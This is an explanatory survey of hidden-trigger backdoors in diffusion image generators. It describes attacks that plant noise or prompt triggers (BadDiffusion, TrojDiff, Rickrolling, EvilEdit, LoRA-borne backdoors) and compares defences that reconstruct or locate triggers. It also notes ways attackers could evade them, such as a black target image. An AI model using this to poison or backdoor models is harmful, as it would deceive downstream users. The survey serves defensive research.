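# Removing hidden triggers from generative models: reconstructing and pruning, or locating and editing

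## How a hidden trigger works in an image generator

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger makes the model produce an output the attacker chose in advance, called the target, but otherwise the model works as its publisher promised. In an image generator, the trigger can be a grey square hidden in random noise or an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful cat", and the target can be one fixed picture, the wrong animal, or a small patch in a corner of the image. Someone who has downloaded such a model and wants to keep using it has to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger, and usually without being sure that one exists.

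Researchers have developed two main repairs, mostly on diffusion models, the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion. One reconstructs the trigger from the model and deletes the parts of the network that respond to it. The other finds the trigger words in a prompt and edits the model so that they lose their effect. Which repair can work depends on whether the trigger enters through the random noise from which the model starts or, if the model takes text, through the prompt.

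### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to undo damage. During training, a program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes random noise into it over $T$ steps. The result after $t$ steps has a simple form:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an array of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one for every pixel value. As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so almost none of the image remains by step $T$. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, for instance, the image has weight 0.5 and the noise has weight 0.87.

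A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and estimates the noise $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) attack DDPM, the standard early diffusion model, which is trained this way.

Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from an array of pure noise $x_T$. At each step the network estimates the noise. Writing $\hat\epsilon$ for that estimate and solving the noising formula for the image gives a guess at the finished picture,

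$$\hat x_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon\right),$$

and the sampler, the piece of code that runs the loop, moves part of the way from $x_t$ towards that guess. In DDPM it also adds a little fresh noise. Then the network estimates again from the slightly cleaner array, and so on down to $t = 1$. Other samplers, such as DDIM, skip steps to save time.

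This type of model is unconditional, which means it generates random images of the kind it was trained on, such as faces or animals. Its input is the starting noise, which users draw at random and have no reason to inspect.

### What a prompt adds

Text-guided models let the user choose what to generate by writing a prompt. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes Stable Diffusion as three modules. An image encoder and decoder convert between images and a smaller array, called the latent, where all the noising and denoising takes place. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors $c$. A denoising network called a U-Net then predicts the noise in the latent $z_t$, with $c$ as an extra input. This prediction is written $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$.

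The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pads the sequence to a fixed length. It then gives each token a vector that also carries information about the words before it. The vector for "cat" in "beautiful cat" therefore differs from the vector for "cat" alone, and phrase triggers rely on this difference.

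The vectors reach the picture through cross-attention, a kind of layer that recurs throughout the U-Net. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, a paper on defence, write it as

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \text{output} = M V,$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the image and the keys $K = W_K c$ and values $V = W_V c$ come from the text. Every region of the image has a query and every token has a key. The better the two match, the more of that token's value flows into that region. The matrix $M$ therefore contains one map per token, which shows where in the image the token acts. In an ordinary prompt the map for "cat" is strong roughly where the cat is. The text vectors pass through only two matrices in each of these layers, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so anyone who changes those two can change what a word does to the image.

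One further step strengthens the prompt's influence. The network makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty text $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$ of at least 1:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big)$$

### A model that passes inspection

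In a 2022 paper, Chou and colleagues defined two aims for a backdoor, high utility and high specificity, which later work has largely kept. High utility means that the model performs about as well as an untampered one on clean inputs. High specificity means that triggered inputs reliably produce the target. In one of their demonstrations, a generator of celebrity faces works normally unless the starting noise contains a pattern shaped like eyeglasses, in which case it produces one particular picture of a cat.

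Their threat model assumes a careful user who measures the quality of the downloaded model's images against the training data and accepts the model only if the scores match what the publisher advertised. This check misses the backdoor because clean inputs never trigger it, and more testing of the same kind would miss it too. An attacker can directly preserve the model's performance on clean prompts, as Zhai and colleagues do, by adding a term to the training objective that keeps its output on those prompts close to that of a clean copy.

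### Triggers in the starting noise

An ordinary run starts from $x_T = \epsilon$. A noise trigger replaces this with

$$x_T = r + \gamma\,\epsilon,$$

where $r$ is a fixed pattern and $\gamma$ sets how much randomness remains. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, use this one expression to cover the three noise-trigger attacks they defend against. In BadDiffusion, the attack from the 2022 paper by Chou and colleagues, $\gamma$ is 1, so the trigger simply shifts the noise by $r$. In TrojDiff, by Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, $r = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$ for a trigger picture $\delta$, which keeps the numbers within the model's usual range. The picture can cover the whole array, such as a faint Hello Kitty blended into the noise, or sit in one place, such as a white square in the bottom right corner.

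The backdoored network has learned a second noising process alongside the normal one. The normal process turns real images into $\epsilon$, and the planted one turns the target into $r + \gamma\epsilon$. The starting point determines which process denoising reverses. The network uses the same weights for both, so a defender cannot find the backdoor by looking for an extra component.

Chen and colleagues also made models that, when triggered, produced varied images of one class instead of a single picture. The class could be one in the training data or one absent from it. Attack success reached 96.9% on face images for classes in the training data and exceeded 98% for absent ones. Both kinds of target are harder to detect than a single picture by checking for many identical outputs.

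TrojDiff assumes that the attacker can also alter the sampler. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) dropped that assumption in *VillanDiffusion*. They report that BadDiffusion fails with one large group of fast samplers, and they built an attack that works with those samplers unmodified. Changing the sampler might therefore disable the trigger in a BadDiffusion model, but it doesn't protect against hidden triggers in general.

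Someone has to put a noise trigger into the model's input, because a random draw of many thousands of numbers will almost never contain a conspicuous pattern $r$. That person must control the starting noise or, in tasks where the model repairs or completes an image, supply the image. A user who draws fresh noise on their own computer is therefore unlikely ever to see the target.

### Triggers in the prompt

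A text trigger can be a rare character, a word, a phrase or a sentence, and it does not change the noise. Attackers have attached text triggers to nearly every part of the model that handles text.

The attack in *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) changes only the text encoder. Its best-known trigger is a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin one, which looks the same but has a different character code. Given a prompt about boats on a lake that contains this letter, the altered encoder outputs roughly the vectors a clean encoder would produce for a description of the singer Rick Astley. The unmodified denoising network then draws him. A milder variant keeps the prompt's content and adds an attribute, such as a style. Few people type Cyrillic letters into English prompts by accident, but Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker might spread the trigger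 through a tool that offers to improve users' prompts.

BadT2I, the attack of Zhai and colleagues, puts the backdoor in the denoising network instead. The text encoder processes the trigger normally, but the network has learned to respond to it by adding a patch to the image, swapping one object for another or applying a style. When the trigger precedes the prompt "a dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella", the model generates a cat in the umbrella. VillanDiffusion also has a text version, which Chou and colleagues present as the first demonstration that a prompt can trigger a backdoor in a text-to-image model whose text encoder is unmodified.

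*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) needs no training. It directly calculates new cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ that map the trigger's vectors to outputs resembling the target's. The edit changes 2.2% of the model's parameters. In one example, "stop sign" produces a speed limit sign. With a phrase trigger such as "beautiful cat", the method preserves the meanings of "beautiful" and "cat", so only the combination triggers the backdoor. This object-replacement backdoor, in which a phrase for one object produces another, is worse for ordinary users than one triggered by a Cyrillic letter, because they will type the trigger themselves.

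Attackers can also plant a backdoor through personalisation, a popular technique for teaching a model a new concept from a handful of pictures. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared backdoors attached to a newly invented token with those attached to an existing one, and found the invented tokens more effective and stealthier. The 2023 preprint of the same paper describes the method as pairing a word with pictures of something else, which changes only one module of the model.

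The tests in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) include MasqLoRA, an attack that hides the backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that users load on top of a model. The trigger in those tests is "cool car". *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) ties the backdoor to a meaning, so the defender has no fixed word to look for.

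### Two entrances, two defences

The two repairs were developed for different kinds of trigger. Diff-Cleanse and its predecessor Elijah reconstruct noise triggers, while T2IShield looks for text triggers. The table shows which attacks the Diff-Cleanse and T2IShield papers address.

| Attack | Trigger | What carries the backdoor | Defence paper that tests against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Noise | Denoising network | Diff-Cleanse |
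| TrojDiff | Noise | Denoising network | Diff-Cleanse |
| VillanDiffusion, noise version | Noise | Denoising network | Diff-Cleanse |
| VillanDiffusion, text version | Text | Adapter on the denoising network | T2IShield |
| Rickrolling | Text | Text encoder | T2IShield |
| BadT2I | Text | Denoising network | Neither |
| EvilEdit | Text | Cross-attention matrices | Neither |
| Personalisation | Text | One fine-tuned module | Neither |

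Only VillanDiffusion meets both defences, and it does so with different triggers.

The split has a technical reason. A noise trigger is an array of continuous numbers, and the array's size is known. Using only the model, a defender can start from a guess, measure how the output responds and improve the guess step by step. Words can't be adjusted gradually like this, and Wang and colleagues judged it infeasible to test every possible token. If a defender finds a suspicious prompt, though, the candidates shrink to the few dozen tokens in it. Trigger localisation, the search within a prompt, therefore needs a triggered prompt, while trigger reconstruction doesn't.

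The tools also fail on attacks they weren't designed for. The T2IShield paper notes that DisDet, a detector that compares the starting noise with ordinary random noise, misses text triggers because they leave the noise unchanged. Jiang and colleagues restrict Diff-Cleanse to unconditional models, partly on the grounds that defenders can counter text-based attacks by checking the text encoder or the distribution of generated images. But checking the encoder would not detect BadT2I, EvilEdit or the text version of VillanDiffusion, because none of them changes it.

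They also regard noise triggers as the broader threat, whereas Zhai and colleagues say attacks on unconditional models have limited application. Zhai and colleagues seem closer to the truth for someone who has downloaded a version of Stable Diffusion, because that person will type prompts and may never work with the noise directly.

### Measuring attacks, detectors and image quality

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. A successful repair lowers it, for example from 95% to 2%. Measuring the ASR requires a way to judge whether each output shows the target. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST*, generate 500 images per attack, ten for each of 50 prompt templates, and use an image classifier to check them. When the target is a single picture, researchers often report the mean squared error between output and target instead. Struppek and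 colleagues doubted that a success rate could describe their attack well, because its effect on an image is more a matter of quality than of yes or no.

Attack success rates (ASR) from different papers are hard to compare. The EvilEdit paper reports success of up to 100%. Li and colleagues, who tested EvilEdit alongside their own text-encoder attack, TWIST, measured its average success at 12.75% over five targets. The papers report different statistics and used different triggers, and Li and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so neither figure is enough to establish how strong EvilEdit is. A defender should still confirm that a backdoor works before claiming to have removed it.

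Image quality usually appears as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. An image-recognition network called Inception converts two sets of images into feature vectors, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

In the TWIST comparison, a clean Stable Diffusion model had an FID of 23.80 on 10,000 ordinary prompts. The EvilEdit model scored 23.86, the Rickrolling model 24.83 and the personalisation model 28.49. Someone checking FID before accepting a download might notice the personalisation model but would miss the other two.

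Detectors need different measures. Suppose a detector examines 200 prompts, 100 triggered and 100 clean, and flags 90 of them, of which 80 are triggered. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are truly triggered, 80/90 or 89%. Recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, 80/100 or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, here 84%. All three shift with the detector's alarm threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on one: it is the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean prompt, with 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. (The TrojDiff paper also reports "precision" and "recall", but there the words refer to the quality of generated images.)

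Test sets with equal numbers of benign and triggered prompts overstate a detector's precision if triggered prompts are rarer in actual use. Li and colleagues, for example, sample 1,000 of each for every attack. If only one prompt in a thousand were triggered, 10,000 prompts would include 10 triggered ones. The detector above would catch 8 of them and raise 999 false alarms. Its recall would still be 80%, but its precision would drop below 1%.

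### Who is exposed

Training a text-to-image model from scratch costs more than most people and companies can afford, so they download checkpoints, which are files of trained weights, from sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. In the EvilEdit paper, Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a tampered copy of a model under an account name that differs from the real publisher's by one character. People also download parts of models, such as text encoders. The three most popular text encoders on Civitai had about 115,000, 64,000 and 18,000 downloads, according to the TWIST paper.

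A backdoor can harm people who never downloaded the model. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that takes a backdoored model, fine-tunes it on its own data and sells access to it. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor. In tests reported in *EvilEdit*, the attack still succeeded up to 90% of the time after 1,500 steps of training on all parameters. The images a backdoored model generates can also spread the harm. *EvilEdit* gives the example of swapped traffic signs, and a developer who added such images to a training set unchecked would pass the error on to a sign-recognition system.

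These threat models are scenarios, and there is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In the TWIST paper, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues that identified a model on Hugging Face as very likely to contain a backdoor. The model had been downloaded more than 33,000 times in the preceding month, which shows that a suspect model can reach many people through a public site. However, this is not a confirmed attack, and Li and colleagues don't describe the model as an image generator. How often backdoored image generators circulate on Hugging Face remains an open question.

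## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Reconstructing a trigger is an established technique for image classifiers. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a defender can try them all. For each label, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest pattern that makes ordinary images receive that label. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, an attacker has probably planted a trigger for it, and the small pattern approximates that trigger. Other detectors add the reconstructed pattern to clean images and report a backdoor if, say, 90% of the labels change.

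Neither method works for a diffusion model, which produces pictures and has no labels. Even a 32 × 32 pixel colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so nobody can try every possible target. Truong and Le (2025) point out in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* that the search would be fairly straightforward if the defender knew the target, because a program could then adjust the input step by step until the model produced it. A defender who doesn't know the target needs to find an effect that a noise trigger has on the model whatever the target is. Researchers have used two such effects. The trigger leaves a trace in the network's noise estimates, and it makes the finished images alike.

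### The shift in the noise estimate

A triggered run starts from noise plus the pattern $r$ and ends with the target, so the pattern has to disappear during sampling. An ordinary sampler only rescales the array, subtracts multiples of the network's noise estimate and adds fresh noise. The pattern can therefore leave the array only if the network includes some of it in its estimates. An, Chou and colleagues (2023) used this observation to build *Elijah*, the first reconstruction method for diffusion models.

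They look for a pattern $\hat r$ that, when added to the input, shifts the network's average output by a multiple of $\hat r$ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t + \lambda_t \hat r,\, t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\, t)\big] = \lambda_{t-1}\,\hat r$$

The averages run over many clean arrays $x_t$, and the factors $\lambda$ set the size of the shift at each step. The second average is close to zero, because on clean inputs the network estimates noise whose mean is zero. Checking the equation at every step would mean generating all the intermediate arrays, which is slow. An and colleagues therefore use only the first denoising step, $t = T$, where the clean input is plain random noise and the whole pattern is still present. The search then minimizes

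$$L(\hat r) = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon + \hat r,\, T)\big] - \lambda\,\hat r\,\big\|, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

The program starts from random values between 0 and 1 and adds them to a batch of noise arrays (100 of them for 32 × 32 images). It runs the network once on the batch, measures how the loss would change with each value of $\hat r$, and adjusts $\hat r$ accordingly. For DDPM models it does this 100 times. An and colleagues chose the value 0.5 by trying settings from 0 to 1 on some of their models and keeping the one that gave the best detection.

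The search returns a pattern for any model, clean or not, so a second stage has to decide whether the pattern means anything. Elijah generates 16 images from noise with $\hat r$ added and computes two scores. One is the uniformity score, the average distance between pairs of images:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\,\|x_i - x_j\|$$

Despite the score's name, a low value means the images are alike. The other score is total variation (the paper's term is "Total Variance loss"), which measures how noisy an image is by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A backdoored model should score low on both because it repeatedly produces the same low-noise image. A clean model was not trained on the pattern and usually produces varied images of poor quality.

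An and colleagues tried two methods of deciding from the scores whether a model contains a hidden trigger. The first trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on clean models and on models that carry a different attack from the one under test. The second uses only clean models and sets a cutoff for each score so that 5% of clean models would fall below it.

Elijah was tested on 151 clean models and 296 backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. The random forest was 98% to 100% accurate for every combination of attack and model type. A cutoff on uniformity alone was 92% to 100% accurate, and one on total variation was 96% to 100% accurate. Detection also remained accurate for square triggers from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 pixels and for poisoning rates from 5% to 90% of the training data.

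Two attempts to build a backdoor that escapes the search also failed. One suppressed the shift at the first step, and the other planted it only from the second step on. Both stopped the backdoor from working, because a triggered run still has to pass through the first step.

The reconstructed patterns often looked different from the real triggers but still produced the target. Training a model to respond to one pattern evidently makes it respond to others too. This makes repair easier, because the defender needs only a pattern that activates the backdoor, which doesn't have to be the original trigger.

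The need for reference models is less convenient. Training the random forest used four fifths of the clean models, about 120. A security team could assemble such a collection, but someone who has downloaded a single checkpoint probably couldn't.

### Cancelling the unknown factor

The weak point in Elijah's equation is $\lambda$, because the attacker's training procedure determines its true value. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, removed it from the problem. They first write the planted noising process of all three attacks in one form,

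$$x_t = a\,x_0 + b(t)\,\epsilon + c(t)\,r,$$

where $x_0$ is the target. The factors $a$ and $b$ are those of normal diffusion, so the defender knows them, while the attacker chooses $c$. On such an input a backdoored network has learned to output roughly $\epsilon + d(t)\,r$, and $d(t)$ depends on the attack and is again unknown.

The trick is to use the same trigger with two different noise arrays, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. Suppose that $r$ is 1 at some pixel and that $d$ is 0.5. If the noise there is 0.3 in one array and −0.8 in the other, the network should output 0.8 and −0.3. Subtracting the known noise leaves 0.5 both times, and subtracting one remainder from the other leaves zero. The result would have been zero for any $d$, so the defender can search for the pattern that makes this difference vanish:

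$$L(r) = \Big\|\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_1, r), t) - \epsilon_1\big] - \big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_2, r), t) - \epsilon_2\big]\Big\| - w\,\|r\|$$

The last term, with a small weight $w$, rewards larger patterns. Without it, the search could settle on a pattern of zeros, since the difference is also zero when nothing is added to the input. The same could happen with Elijah's loss, which has no term to prevent it.

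To build $x_t$, the defender needs the target $x_0$, which is still unknown. TERD therefore reconstructs the trigger in two stages. The estimation stage uses only the last 1% of the noising process, where so little of the image is left that random noise can replace the target. After 3,000 rounds, this stage yields a rough trigger. In the refinement stage, TERD feeds the rough trigger to a fast 10-step sampler and treats the resulting picture as the target. It can then apply the loss at both ends of the process, where the array is almost all noise and where it is almost all image. After another 1,000 rounds, the trigger is usually closer to the original.

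Both stages improve detection. Averaged over the three attacks, estimation alone correctly identified 89% of backdoored models but only 33% of clean ones, while refinement alone correctly identified 78% of backdoored models and all of the clean ones. The two together classified every model correctly. The search took 11 to 24 minutes on one data-centre GPU, less than 1% of the time it takes to train such a model.

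TERD also examines the reconstructed trigger to decide whether a model has a backdoor, whereas Elijah's detector examines the images the trigger produces. Elijah assumes that these images are alike, and Mo and colleagues object that TrojDiff can produce a whole class of varied images. For each value of the array, TERD computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between noise with the trigger and ordinary noise. When the trigger only shifts the noise, this equals $r_i^2/2$ for the $i$-th value. In a clean model, the search ends with values near zero everywhere. A trigger that covers the whole image raises the average divergence, while a small patch barely changes the average but raises the variance. The detector flags a model if either the average or the variance is more than three standard deviations above its mean for clean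 models.

The same calculation can screen inputs. The program blocks a noise array if it is more probable under noise with the reconstructed trigger than under ordinary noise. The check takes under 0.003 seconds, so a company that runs a suspect model as a service could filter requests while it decides what to do about the model.

In their main test, on small CIFAR-10 images, Mo and colleagues classified all models correctly. They also report 100% accuracy for the same detector, without retraining, on models of higher-resolution faces. Elijah did much worse in their tests than in its original paper. With a trained detector, and going by the paper's definitions, it recognised every clean model in the BadDiffusion test but only 52% of the backdoored ones. In the TrojDiff test it flagged every model, including all the clean ones.

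Part of the gap may come from the reference models. Mo and colleagues trained TERD's detector on only 5 clean and 50 backdoored models, all with the same trigger and target. If Elijah had to learn from an equally narrow set, the comparison would fairly test how well it works with limited reference models, but it wouldn't contradict the results An and colleagues got with a broader collection.

### Following the trigger over more steps

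Elijah uses one denoising step. TERD runs a short chain of steps to guess the target, but applies its loss only near the ends of the process. PureDiffusion, the method of Truong and Le, follows the trigger through the first 50 steps, which requires a value of $\lambda_t$ for each of them. They obtain it by reasoning that the network must remove, at each step, about as much of the trigger as the planted noising process added there. For BadDiffusion this gives

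$$\lambda_t \approx \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the factor for a single step and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the factors up to step $t$.

This formula also gives almost exactly the value of 0.5 that An and colleagues found for Elijah by trial and error. In the standard DDPM schedule, $\alpha_T$ is 0.98 and $\bar\alpha_T$ is almost 0, so the formula gives $1/(1+0.99)$, or 0.503, for BadDiffusion. Mo and colleagues called 0.5 a compromise between 1, which they took to be right for BadDiffusion, and 0, which they derived for TrojDiff. Their value for BadDiffusion is inconsistent with the formula, but 0 is plausible for TrojDiff because that attack supplies its own sampler, which can remove the trigger without using the network.

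The formula differs from attack to attack, and a defender won't know which attack to assume. Truong and Le instead measure the factors by planting a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model and recording how strongly it appears in the network's output at each step. In their experiments, the factors hardly changed with the trigger or the target, so values measured with the planted trigger should also work for the hidden one. Unlike the formula, this measurement requires extra training.

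With the factors in hand, the program picks one of the first 50 steps at random, runs the sampler that far with the current guess $\hat r$ in the starting noise, and reduces

$$L_{\text{MDS}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \lambda_t\,\hat r\big\|^2.$$

After 30 rounds it switches to a second loss, which compares two noise arrays in nearly the same way as TERD does, and continues for 500 rounds. In a test of each component, triggers from $L_{\text{MDS}}$ alone produced the target 93% of the time but looked rather unlike the originals. Triggers from the second loss alone were closer to the originals but reached an ASR of only 73%. Using both losses kept the high ASR and gave the closest match.

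Following more steps raises the ASR but takes more memory and time, since each adjustment has to pass back through every step. At 50 steps, a search took about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

PureDiffusion flags a model if either of two tests is positive. The first is positive if images generated without the reconstructed trigger differ from one another at least five times as much as images generated with it. The second is TERD's check on the trigger itself. An attacker can defeat either test alone. The image test was right only 66% of the time when one model had three different targets, and the trigger test was right 47% of the time when the trigger was shaped to resemble ordinary noise. The combined detector scored about 98% in both cases.

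Truong and Le then ran all three methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The default triggers, such as a grey box or a small stop sign, came from the attack papers. Truong and Le chose the difficult triggers themselves, including a large stop sign and warning signs. The table shows the share of models that each method classified correctly.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
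|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 33.4% | 41.2% | 95.1% |
| TrojDiff | Default | 57.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 38.2% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 27.7% | 91.3% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 28.3% | 32.6% | 82.7% |

Most of Elijah's scores were below the 67% that a detector would get by flagging every model in this test. On difficult triggers, TERD still correctly identified most clean models, but it caught only 12% of the BadDiffusion backdoors and 6% of the VillanDiffusion ones. PureDiffusion itself missed about a quarter of the VillanDiffusion backdoors with difficult triggers.

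The cause lies in the reconstruction. On one DDPM model with the large stop sign as its trigger, the triggers reconstructed by Elijah and TERD never produced the target, while PureDiffusion's produced it 69% of the time. Elijah and TERD also struggled to recover a working trigger when the backdoor was weakly planted, with only about 10% of the training data poisoned.

These retests call for some caution because each comes from a group presenting a rival method, and Truong and Le picked the difficult triggers to challenge the older defences. The retests also differ on how Elijah fails. In the TrojDiff test of Mo and colleagues, it flagged every model, whereas Truong and Le found that it cleared 87% of clean models and missed more than half of the backdoored ones, even with default triggers. Both groups found that Elijah's near-perfect score from 2023 doesn't hold when the triggers and reference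 models change. TERD, which had a perfect score in 2024, still performs reasonably well on familiar triggers but very poorly on several unfamiliar ones.

### Searching for images that come out alike

Diff-Cleanse, also from 2024, analyzes the finished pictures instead of the noise estimates. Jiang and colleagues reason that an attacker wants high specificity, so a working trigger must make the model's output much less varied. They therefore search for the pattern that reduces variety the most. The paper calls this a black-box search, although the defender has full access to the model's weights.

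Each search begins with a batch of random noise arrays and a random pattern $\hat r$. The program adds the pattern to every array and runs the sampler to the end. CLIP's image encoder then converts each finished picture into a vector $z_i$, and similar pictures get vectors that point in similar directions. For a batch of $N$ pictures, the similarity loss is

$$\ell_s = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i, z_j).$$

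Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If all the pictures are identical, the loss is 0.

Minimizing this loss alone does not reliably find the planted trigger, because clean models also contain patterns that make their generated images nearly identical. Jiang and colleagues call these patterns natural triggers. Ordinary training produces them by accident, and their "targets" are typically images such as solid black or noise. A search that rewards only similarity can easily find a natural trigger instead of the planted one in a backdoored model, and it would flag every clean model it examined as backdoored.

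To steer the search away from natural triggers, Jiang and colleagues assume that an attacker's target is a recognisable picture. They measure the entropy $H_i$ of each image, which is low when the pixel values are predictable and high when they are random. A black image has almost none, and pure noise has the most. The entropy loss penalises images that fall outside a permitted range:

$$\ell_e = \sum_i \Big[\max(H_i - 8.5,\ 0) + \max(0.1 - H_i,\ 0)\Big]$$

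An image with an entropy of 6 adds nothing to this sum, while one with an entropy of 9 adds 0.5. The total loss is $\ell_s + \lambda\,\ell_e$, where $\lambda$ is now a weight that the program adjusts to keep the two terms similar in size. The program changes $\hat r$ to reduce the total and generates a new batch, repeating these steps for at most 100 rounds.

The range is wide, but narrowing it to between 1.0 and 7.5 made little difference. Removing the entropy loss entirely reduced detection accuracy from 1.00 to 0.65 for BadDiffusion, from 0.97 to 0.51 for VillanDiffusion and from 1.00 to 0.75 for TrojDiff. In the cases that failed, the reconstructed trigger produced plain colours or noise, as the theory of natural triggers predicts. An attacker could exploit the assumption behind the range by choosing a black image as the target, because the entropy loss would then push the search away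 from the real trigger.

After every round, the program checks whether it has found a backdoor by computing the Max Similarity Cluster Ratio, the share of the batch that belongs to the largest group of similar images. Two images count as similar if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.9, and the program reports a backdoor once the ratio reaches 0.5.

For 256 × 256 images the batch holds 20 pictures, because a larger one would not fit in the GPU's memory. If 12 of the 20 show the same pink hat and the other 8 show different faces, the ratio for the largest group is 12/20 = 0.6, and the program stops and reports a backdoor. With 9 hats the ratio would be 0.45 and the search would continue. The program needs 10 similar pictures out of 20 to report a backdoor, so it can detect one even if the trigger fails almost half the time.

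The printed formula differs slightly from this description because it divides the number of similar pairs by the number of images. If 12 of 20 images have matching hats, they make 66 pairs, and the formula gives 66/20 = 3.3, although a share can't exceed 1. Taken literally, it would also raise an alarm over 5 similar images in 20, since they make 10 pairs and 10/20 reaches the threshold of 0.5. A reimplementation should count similar images instead of pairs, because the threshold is meant for a share of images.

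Jiang and colleagues evaluated Diff-Cleanse on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models and compared its trigger search with Elijah's. In the table, accuracy is the share of models classified correctly. ASR is the attack success rate of the reconstructed trigger, so a higher value is better for the defender.

| Attack and model | Elijah accuracy | Elijah ASR | Diff-Cleanse accuracy | Diff-Cleanse ASR |
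|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ faces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CelebA-HQ faces | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based model, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ faces | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
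| TrojDiff, single picture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff, class in the training data | – | – | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| TrojDiff, class outside the training data | – | – | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The difference is greatest for VillanDiffusion, where Elijah's triggers had an ASR of 0.00 to 0.12 and Diff-Cleanse's reached 0.83 to 1.00. In two of those rows, Elijah classified every model correctly even though its triggers almost never produced the target. Its two scores evidently differed between clean and backdoored models even when the reconstruction had failed. Correct classification may be enough to reject a downloaded model, but the owner never sees the target, and Jiang and colleagues argue that an alarm is hard to trust without such visual evidence.

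Diff-Cleanse's detector also needs no reference models, which makes it the most practical of the four for someone with one suspect file. On CIFAR-10 models, the search took 2 to 8 minutes. It was slowest for BadDiffusion because that attack requires the original 1,000-step DDPM sampler.

Truong and Le compared PureDiffusion only with Elijah and TERD, so it is unknown how well Diff-Cleanse would handle their difficult triggers. Jiang and colleagues did include triggers of up to 18 × 18 pixels on 32 × 32 images, so size alone is unlikely to make their search fail. However, all their results come from their own tests, and TERD's record on unfamiliar triggers is a reason to wait for independent results.

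### What the searches assume

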